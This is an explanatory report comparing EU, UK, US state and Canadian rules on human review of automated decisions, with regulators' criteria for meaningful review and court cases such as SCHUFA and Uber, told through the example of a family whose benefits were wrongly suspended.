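Article 86 gives the family its own right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This could be very useful in an appeal, since it might reveal the double wage. But Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a second decision, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

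Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The main duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems under product safety laws on 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

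The GDPR and the AI Act leave different gaps. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, even a simple comparison of two databases, but only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The AI Act also covers decisions in which humans take part, provided the system meets its definition of AI, which a comparison like HMRC's arguably doesn't. An office that matches payroll records by fixed rules and has a caseworker approve each suspension could fall outside both laws.

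### The UK: permission with safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The old rule generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions by automated means alone. They may now do so on almost any lawful basis, with tight restrictions remaining mainly for sensitive data. They must provide safeguards for every significant decision made this way.

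Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards for all significant decisions that are solely automated. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British family could therefore rely on these safeguards against a public office without looking for a separate one in benefits law. Britain allows automated decisions more readily than the EU does, but its text is clearer about a benefit claimant's right to human intervention.

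*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision, and if it is meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. Human intervention happens afterwards, at the affected person's request, and must include a real possibility of changing the decision. An organisation can't replace human intervention with spot checks, because the affected person has no way to start one.

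The information must come with the decision and be about the person's own case. For a refused loan, it might include the data the lender used, the period they covered and the risk factors the system found. In the family's case, such a letter might mention two wages. The office would then have a month to act on a request, or three in complex cases, the same as under the GDPR. Under the safeguards, it does not have to restore the benefit while it reviews the case.

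### California: opting out, and a check before dismissal

One of California's two sets of rules consists of regulations under its consumer privacy law. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work and health care. They don't apply to public agencies, so the family would have no rights under them against a benefits office but would have some against a large company that rejected its application for a flat.

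The rules apply to automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that uses computation "to replace human decision-making or substantially replace" it. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, a human counts as involved only if the person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A letting agent who approves every rejection without looking at the file doesn't meet this test, so the company's program would still count as replacing human decision-making.

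Companies must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its logic on request and let them opt out. An applicant who opts out avoids the program instead of asking somebody to check its work. Taft points out that a company will therefore probably need a second process that works without the technology. However, a company can generally refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a qualified human. Many companies may prefer this, since only people who are unhappy with the result are likely to appeal. Narrower exceptions cover some uses in hiring and managing staff.

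The second law, SB 947, also called the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill. The law covers only discipline and dismissal, and applies to most private and public employers. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system. If they "primarily" rely on one, a human must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other relevant material, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews.

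If a warehouse's attendance software marked a worker for dismissal because of six absences, the manager would have to compare the dates with the leave records. If she found that four were approved sick days, the employer could not use the output to dismiss him. The employer may not use an output that nobody can corroborate, or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The check is a form of prior approval, since the notice telling the worker of the decision must also confirm that a human has reviewed it. The notice must name a contact, and the worker can ask for a description of his own data that the system used. SB 947 gives him no right to a second review. A union contract can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly, regulates pay and conditions, and protects against algorithmic discrimination. Another National Law Review article says that the law also excludes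 gig workers and argues that its enforcement is too weak. Workers can't sue under it for lost wages or emotional distress, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. They depend mainly on the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it, though they may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf.

### Colorado: a review if it is commercially reasonable

Colorado replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies when an automated system "materially influenced" a consequential decision, even if a caseworker was involved, so its trigger is much wider than the GDPR's. According to the law firm Duane Morris, it covers fields including employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. A family in Colorado could probably use the law against a benefits office that only took the score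 as advice, assuming the office counts as a deployer.

After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The statute defines this review in more detail than the European laws define human intervention. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for the family would include the payslips but not the score. She must not default to the system's output, and must know enough about the system to understand its limits and the main factors behind the result.

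This right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". As written, the exception is broad, because a careful review of a small claim can easily cost more than the claim is worth. Rules that Colorado's Department of Law proposed in August 2026 would narrow it by requiring the deployer to prove, with specific evidence, that a review was not commercially reasonable. The factors would include the cost of the review, the size of the organisation, the magnitude of the harm and whether the result can be reversed.

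The proposed rules would presume that a review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. The deployer could rebut this presumption only by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The family and the office could still disagree about whether the suspension is reversible, as they could under UNESCO's paragraph 26, but the proposed rules would require the office to have evidence for its view.

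The rules would also give the deployer 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review and provide reasons specific to the evidence. If the office took the full 30 days to send its explanation and the family asked for a review the same day, the answer could arrive 75 days after the suspension. But the deployer would have to put the adverse decision on hold during the review "where possible". None of the other laws described here requires this, and it may help a family with rent due more than a shorter deadline would.

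These details may still change. Colorado's attorney general is supposed to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. The Legal 500 reported on 10 November 2026 that the state had scheduled a public hearing for 26 October and that rulemaking was still under way.

The attorney general also can't enforce the law for now. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law, and on 27 April the court entered an order that the parties had agreed to. According to The Legal 500, the order bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations of either the old law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. If Colorado adopted them on 15 December, the request could arrive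 as late as 12 January, and the judge would then need time to rule. The statute remains valid, so deployers will owe the duty from 1 January, but at first they will probably face no state penalty for ignoring it.

### Canada: more human involvement for more serious decisions

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal rule for federal departments rather than an Act of Parliament. It applies to systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them, but not to national security systems. Before using such a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns an impact level from I to IV.

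The levels depend largely on how serious, lasting and reversible the effects are. Level I effects are minor, brief and reversible, and Level II effects are moderate and probably reversible in the short term. At these levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. Level III covers serious effects that are hard to reverse, and Level IV covers irreversible ones. At both, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points where people intervene.

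This is close to what UNESCO's paragraph 26 recommends, but Canada's directive includes a procedure for deciding which cases are hard to reverse. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so an office that wanted to avoid hiring caseworkers could argue for Level II. But it has to publish the results, so outsiders can challenge the answers. The affected person gets an explanation and information about any existing recourse, but the directive doesn't create a new right to a human reviewer.

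### The laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Who must be able to act | What they must be able to do | By when | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone acting for the organisation | Intervene and deal with a challenge | One month, or up to three | The prohibition yields to contract, authorising law or explicit consent |
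| EU AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | The deployer's trained staff | Understand, disregard, override or reverse outputs; stop the system | While the system is in use; main Annex III duties from 2 December 2027 | Systems without significant risk; "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| UK GDPR, Arts. 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone acting for the organisation | Review the decision and be able to change it | One month, or up to three | Sensitive data face tighter limits |
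| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The consumer, by opting out, or a human who hears appeals | Avoid the technology, or change the decision | Notice before use; compliance by 1 January 2027 | No opt-out where a human appeal exists; some employment uses |
| California, SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | A human whom the employer directs | Corroborate the output, or bar its use | Before notice to the worker; from 1 July 2027 | Gig workers; union contracts that waive the rules |
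| Colorado, SB 26-189 | System materially influenced an adverse consequential decision | A trained reviewer with authority | Approve, modify or override the decision | 45 days under the proposed rules; Act in effect from 1 January 2027 | Review not commercially reasonable |
| Canada's directive | Federal system makes or supports an administrative decision | An official, at Levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Before the decision | Levels I and II; national security systems |

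### How a token human changes the family's rights

These laws differ mainly in whether they still apply when a human takes part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the UK safeguards and California's privacy regulations apply only if no human took a real part. Colorado's law applies whenever the system materially influenced the result, and the AI Act and Canada's directive also cover systems that only advise an official.

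If a benefits office suspends a payment automatically and no caseworker sees the file, all the laws that cover public benefits apply. Depending on the country, the office must justify the automation or provide safeguards.

Suppose the office adds a caseworker who approves every suspension without opening a file. The score and the result don't change, but the office can now record that a person made each decision. If that record stands, the decision doesn't count as solely automated, so the prohibition in Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither does any right to human intervention that depends on it, even though nobody has reviewed the case.

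The record that a caseworker decided the family's case should not stand, because regulators require the human's influence to be real. The UK Parliament wrote "meaningful human involvement" into the statute, though it also gave ministers the power to define by regulation what counts. The EU's highest court limited a similar way around the rules when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the automated decision. But the family first has to discover the problem, and an office that believes, or pretends, that its caseworkers decide has no reason to send the notice the law requires for automated decisions. The family would get an ordinary letter and would have to suspect that nobody had read the file, then prove it.

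A conscientious caseworker can also put the decision outside Article 22 and the UK safeguards. She might open the file, see two wage entries under two company names and wrongly conclude that the father has two jobs. Because she has made a real human decision, the family has no right under those laws to ask for another person to review it, although the data error has cost them as much as it would have in an automated decision. In Colorado the family could still ask for a review, because the score influenced her.

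There is a reasonable case for the narrow trigger, because it directs the duty to cases that nobody has looked at, and people may already have an ordinary appeal when an official has decided. A wider trigger covers a very large number of decisions, since programs now sort or score many of the files that officials and companies handle. Legislators who choose the wider trigger tend to weaken the duty. Colorado limits its review to what is commercially reasonable, and the AI Act gives affected people an explanation instead of a review. The GDPR's right to human intervention, by contrast, has no exception for cost where it applies.

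A law that covers every decision a machine influenced needs some limit, and Canada's limit seems better than Colorado's. The family's need for human review depends partly on how hard the decision is to undo, but not on what the review costs. Colorado's proposed rules move in Canada's direction by adding harm and reversibility to the factors, but they would still weigh them against cost.

California's SB 947 deals most directly with the problem of proof. An employer can't avoid the law by having a manager sign the dismissal, because the corroboration rule also covers employers who rely "primarily" on a system. The statute doesn't define "primarily", and employers will no doubt argue that the score was one factor among many. But once somebody shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed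 the rules on review and notice. A British or EU claimant who suspects that the human review was only a formality usually starts with much less evidence, because the organisation that made the decision holds the records of who opened the file and for how long.

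## How regulators tell a real human review from a nominal one

Organisations are often wrong about whether their staff really review a system's output. When the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, most employers thought the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

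In one case study, a tool rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager had been trained to review every score, but she spent her time on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same process can therefore give some people a real review and others a nominal one.

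The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, faced a similar uncertainty at the country's tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. The administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to an August 2025 letter, the authority replied that the administration still had to establish whether the intervention was meaningful. Surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight therefore call for caution. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites one in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

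### The 2018 guidelines and what regulators have added

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic rule in guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, adopted in February 2018. A controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a program's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses, and record in it how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. The Dutch tax administration had carried out such an assessment for fewer than 10% of its selection tools.

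Four regulators have since expanded on this rule:

- Spain's data protection authority quotes the guidelines in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* and recommends assessing a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.
- The Dutch authority consulted on a draft tool, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. It published the final version on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its four parts, which cover the reviewers, the technology, the process and governance.
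- The EDPS followed its September 2025 report on human oversight with the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026.
- The UK regulator set out five criteria in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human should review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

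The UK text can still change. The ICO took comments until 29 May and plans to use the finished guidance for a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

These documents show what a regulator is likely to look for, but a court may disagree with them. The EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance test, and the Dutch authority says that not every question in its tool applies to every process. The Dutch authority drew its criteria from the 2018 guidelines, academic research, some rulings and its own staff's experience. These are good grounds for expecting an office to meet the criteria, but they don't establish that doing so reduces mistakes. Establishing that would require comparing an office's error rates before and after the change.

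### Authority, and a moment to use it

The Spanish authority gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole case. A judge decides the case with the help of an algorithm's prediction that the prisoner will reoffend. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so his involvement doesn't make the process any less automated.

Reviewers can also have authority on paper that they cannot use in practice. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, a monitoring program emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to change anything in the system. Under the EDPS checklist, the job description should mention the power to override, the override button should be easy to reach, and staff should be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a wider fault.

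The ICO also requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to a person. The benefits office's five-day cancellation rule could meet this requirement, but only for the files that a caseworker opens before the deadline. The others would become solely automated decisions when the deadline passed.

### Something to look at besides the score

A reviewer who sees only the number 87 cannot tell that the program counted one wage twice. The Dutch draft says reviewers should have access to information that the algorithm did not use, and room to decide what is relevant. Its examples are an amount that looks like fraud because someone misplaced a comma, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer who could see the field and ask about it would quickly understand either case.

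The order and look of the information also matter. A reviewer who first sees a red risk score, or the label "potential fraudster", may judge everything that follows more suspiciously. The Dutch draft therefore suggests having reviewers sometimes decide a case before the algorithm gives its output, a technique known as cognitive forcing. The EDPS checklist calls for a confidence score beside each output, which may work against independent judgment. Confidence scores could help a caseworker find the doubtful cases, but a score of 87 marked "95% confident" might also discourage her from looking further.

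The regulators seem to differ on how far beyond the program's own data a reviewer must go. The ICO gives the example of a personnel manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing the clocking-in data, and accepts this as meaningful involvement. In a similar Dutch example, the reviewer notices that a warehouse worker who clocked in late had a dentist's appointment that day, which the clocking-in data would not have shown. The Spanish authority is closer to the Dutch, because it wants reviewers to have contextual data that the automated decision left out. In the family's case, payroll data alone might be enough, since it contains the two identical wages, but the father's payslips would settle the matter.

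### Competence and time

The most useful question about competence in the Dutch draft is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. Someone who couldn't has little basis for disagreeing with the algorithm. The reviewer also needs a general idea of how the system reaches its results and how often it is wrong. Where one person can't know both the subject and the system, as in some medical settings, the draft suggests a team. The EDPS checklist adds regular tests in which staff decide without the system, and training exercises based on the system's known failures.

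None of these regulators sets a minimum number of minutes per file. The Dutch authority says the ideal amount of time depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas. The Spanish authority uses simple arithmetic to show when a workload is impossible. Somebody who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day has to read 21 pages a minute. The EDPS wants a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. In its letter to the tax administration, the Dutch authority warned that time pressure or an unclear system can undermine a reviewer's contribution so much that the decision counts as solely automated.

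### Recording disagreement without punishing it

Regulators want records because they can't watch caseworkers at work. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a human took part in each decision. In *Human review*, it also expects a log of every override, with reasons, for use in audits.

Such a log can discourage reviewers from making the changes it is meant to record. Polish employment services warned their advisers in a handbook that the system recorded every change. According to research cited in the Dutch draft, a trainer told staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm. The Dutch authority would let reviewers overrule the system without being punished for honest mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. The Spanish authority would also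 check whether reviewers face limits on how many decisions they may dispute, or pressure to justify the money spent on the system.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing would help. If a caseworker must write a paragraph to cancel a suspension but only click to approve it, approving is easier. The Dutch draft similarly expects trained reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

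### Where the regulators differ

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. The ICO asks only whether a human could exercise real influence and did. So a careful caseworker who mistakes the father's two wage entries for two jobs has carried out a meaningful review by the ICO's criteria, but arguably not by the EDPS's definition. The ICO's criteria are easier to enforce because a regulator can check what the caseworker did without deciding the case again, but a review can meet them without helping anyone.

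The ICO also excludes some systems that the others include. If a human sets a simple rule and a program applies it, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card, the ICO considers the decision the human's. The fraud score evaluates a person's data, so it would count as a decision. An office that suspends benefits because two databases don't match might claim the exception. The Dutch authority applied its criteria to the tax administration's tools even though only a few used machine learning, and the EDPS explicitly includes systems that follow predefined rules.

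Regulators also differ on the number of reviewers. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to independently check decisions with legal effects, such as the withdrawal of funds. The Spanish authority mentions a second supervisor for some cases, while one person can meet the ICO's five criteria.

### Two hundred files a day

Suppose the benefits office gives one caseworker 200 proposed suspensions in a seven-hour day, which leaves her 2.1 minutes for each. Her screen shows the score and the buttons "approve" and "cancel". She knows the benefits rules well, but nobody has explained how the program calculates the score.

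| Criterion | The office now | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can cancel, but a supervisor must countersign | She can cancel or postpone a suspension herself; a team leader can stop the program |
| Information | The score | Payroll entries, payslips and case notes first; the score once she has noted a provisional view |
| Competence | Knows benefits, not the program | Training on how the score works and on past failures, such as duplicate wages |
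| Time | 2.1 minutes | Ten minutes, plus twenty if she has to contact somebody |
| Freedom from reprisal | A target of 200 files; cancellations slow her down | A daily maximum and no target |
| Records | Her name and the time of the click | Documents opened, time spent, and reasons for either result |
| Testing | None | Four files with planted errors a day across the office |

The present process would very probably fail. The lack of information is enough on its own to make it fail, and more time wouldn't help, because after an hour with the file the reviewer would still know only that the score was 87. The decisions would then count as solely automated, so the prohibition in Article 22 would apply in the EU and the statutory safeguards would apply in the UK.

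The redesign is expensive. If an ordinary file takes ten minutes, and one in five takes another twenty because the caseworker has to ring the employer or the family, 200 files take 2,800 minutes. The planted files add 40 minutes. If each caseworker spends six hours a day on files and a seventh on training, breaks and discussing hard cases, the office needs eight caseworkers instead of one. If the first caseworkers want to suspend 120 of the 200 claims, and a colleague spends ten minutes on a second, independent check of each, the office needs twelve.

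The office also keeps paying while a caseworker waits for an answer. If it holds 40 claims for a week at £150 each, it pays out £6,000, but it loses only the money that goes to ineligible claimants and can't be recovered. All these figures are assumptions. An office could get real ones by following the Dutch suggestion to run through the process several times with its reviewers, using synthetic files if necessary.

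An office that can afford only one caseworker could have her review about 25 files a day properly. It could not treat the other 175 as reviewed, since the ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as human review. It could raise the threshold until about 25 claims a day cross it and accept missing some fraud. In the UK, it could also admit that the process is solely automated and provide the safeguards. This would be cheaper and more honest than the current process, but the family would get a human review only after its payments had stopped.

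Repairing the program may be the best use of a small budget. The EDPS holds that an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and it warns against assuming that systems will automatically hand unusual cases to a person. In its September 2025 report, it suggests that a welfare system should detect income records that conflict with a person's declared income and alert a human. A check for identical wages under two employer names would probably cost far less than seven more salaries, and it would have spared this family. Caseworkers would still be needed for mistakes that nobody had foreseen.

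### What a low override rate proves

Regulators can most easily measure how often reviewers change the program's result. The EDPS lists override frequency among the possible performance indicators for oversight, and the Dutch authority calls it a starting point for further investigation. This caution is justified because a low rate can mean two very different things.

Suppose the program proposes 1,000 suspensions and the caseworkers cancel 20, an override rate of 2%. The rate would be the same whether the program was wrong in 20 cases and they caught every one, or wrong in 200 and they caught only 20, so 180 families wrongly lost their money.

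The override rate is *r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. A regulator can learn only *r* from the log. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the program may make many errors, or the caseworkers may distrust it and cancel justified suspensions, which the Dutch draft calls algorithmic aversion.

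To estimate *e*, the office can draw a random sample of the program's proposals and have experienced staff decide them from the documents, without seeing the score. If the office also wants to know how much fraud the program misses, it should include claims the program left alone. To estimate *c*, it can plant files with known errors. The Dutch draft calls this mystery shopping, and the EDPS recommends it when it harms neither the reviewers' performance nor any individual. The ICO expects a log of overrides but lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. Planted files without errors would give an estimate of *f*.

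A test with 20 planted errors is enough to tell an attentive reviewer from a passive one, though not a good reviewer from a very good one. If a caseworker catches 18 of the 20, her true detection rate is probably between about 70% and 97%. If she catches two, it is probably between about 3% and 30%. The test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and staff may learn to recognise the planted files.

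A regulator should also compare caseworkers. If the office assigns files at random and one caseworker cancels 10% of suspensions while another cancels none, at least one of them is probably not judging the cases well. The time spent on each file and the documents opened can show that a review was impossible, as they would for the caseworker with 200 files. Complaints and successful appeals may point to errors that the reviewers missed, although many people never complain.

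A minimum override rate would be a poor requirement, because caseworkers could meet it by cancelling a few suspensions at random, and an office with an accurate program would have to overturn correct decisions to comply. A regulator could more sensibly require the office to measure how often its program errs and what share of those errors its reviewers catch, and to produce both figures on request. If the office has never measured them, the regulator can learn almost nothing from its 2% override rate about whether anyone would have noticed the family's second wage.

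## What courts and enforcement cases have decided

Since 2023, judges and data protection authorities have had to decide how Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, applies to credit scores that banks rarely question and to companies whose software blocks drivers' accounts. When a human reviewer nearly always follows the program, a regulator with enough time can test whether the reviewer is passive or the program is just accurate, but a court has to rule on the evidence the parties bring.

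These cases are good evidence of how the rule works once somebody has proved the facts, but they can't show how common such decisions are, because each case requires someone to discover that a program made the decision and then pursue the matter for years. In a Dutch survey from April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

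### SCHUFA: a score that settles the matter

A German bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. It relied on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to meet their payments. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase data that she considered wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so OQ sued the authority. In October 2021 the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU).

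A bank employee could have granted the loan anyway. But a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a credit score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person (order reproduced by the law firm Michalsons). The court's main reason was that a contrary ruling would have left a gap in protection. The credit agency, SCHUFA, could explain the score but claimed it made no decision, while the bank made the decision but could not explain a score it had not calculated. OQ would have had rights only against the bank, which could not honour them.

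The agency itself therefore falls under the prohibition, as TLT's *SCHUFA case* points out, and needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law on credit scoring provides one.

It was enough for the Court that the score determined nearly all of the bank's refusals, whether or not they were correct. This is a sensible test of who really decides, but it might also cover a bank whose staff read every file and agree with an accurate score 97 times in 100. The Court set no percentage, so lower courts have to work out how strongly a decision must depend on the score.

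The order also covers only credit agencies and contracts. If a private firm sold the benefits office its fraud score, and the office suspended nearly every family scoring above 80, the same reasoning would make the firm a decision-maker. But a judge would first have to extend the ruling to cover this case.

Making the agency responsible also has a drawback. Someone in OQ's position may have to persuade SCHUFA to correct the score and the bank to grant the loan, because neither can do both.

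### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation good enough to argue with

A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract for insufficient credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. There was no sign that anyone at either company had looked at her case. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

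She won that case but did not get the information. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, Dun & Bradstreet offered only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the order, and the dispute over enforcement reached the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated decision must let the person understand and challenge it. The credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not count as an explanation. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

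A useful letter to the family with the double wage would read something like, "We counted two wages from two employers. With one wage, your score would have been 30." The father would see the mistake at once. A letter listing "income, household size and payment history" as factors would be accurate but wouldn't help him find the mistake.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which privately weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This is workable, but it adds another round of proceedings for the person seeking the explanation. The judgment gave CK a right to know why the operator had refused her a phone contract, but it did not oblige the operator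 to reconsider.

### What German courts have done since

OQ's case returned to the Wiesbaden court, which ruled in late 2025, four years after referring it. SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced her score of 85.96% or how they were weighted, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, reports that SCHUFA must improve its explanation and that Hesse's authority must take action against SCHUFA but may choose how. The case therefore won OQ a better explanation, which she will receive only once the authority has acted.

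Other claimants have had mixed results. In April 2025 a court in Bayreuth ordered an agency to explain how each type of data affected a claimant's score. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the agency could not rely on trade secrecy as a defence, and a person who feels powerless in the face of opaque processing may be able to claim damages. In another ruling in Gesetze Bayern, the court dismissed the claim because no Article 22 decision existed, so the agency did not have to explain its logic. The court also accepted the trade secrecy defence. In a further case in Gesetze Bayern, an appeal court gave notice that it intended to reject the appeal of a claimant who had lost before the Augsburg Regional Court.

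Part of the difference probably comes from the SCHUFA test itself. A score becomes a decision only when somebody else relies on it, so a claimant who can't point to a particular refusal may have no case under Article 22. In the Bremen Regional Court case, the claimant's score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance, and the court awarded him €1,000, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The court also held that an automated SCHUFA score is not permitted if it has a negative legal effect on the person.

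Authorities have also acted without an individual lawsuit. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### Amsterdam, 2023: reviewers who were only symbolic

In the credit cases, hardly anyone claimed that a person had studied the file. Uber did make that claim after it deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Drivers challenged the company in the Netherlands, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber said that specialist staff had examined the software's findings and then decided, and a district court accepted this in 2021.

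In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that its staff had meaningfully reviewed the automated decisions. The judges considered the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court counted this lack of evidence against Uber, which is important because claimants seldom have the records of a review.

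In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how its software treated drivers, including their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Drivers also won an order for information from Uber, but Uber did not supply all of it, and later that year a judge ordered the company to pay €584,000, according to *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency*, a report on Investing.com. The missing information had made it harder for drivers to contest their dismissals. Under Dutch law such penalties go to the party that won the order, so the drivers may have received some money, but the penalty did not reopen their accounts.

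The appeal judges did not say how much review would have been enough. They could decide the case without doing so because Uber had shown so little evidence of human review. A company with thorough records of a mediocre review would be harder to judge.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, announced an €824,990,000 fine on Uber. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

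The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL, the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

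According to the announcement, which Paganini (2026) quotes at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked how people drove and what customers thought of them. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud. Reuters gives the examples of taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to a temporary block, and ratings that stayed low led to a permanent one. The announcement adds, "There was no human assessment here."

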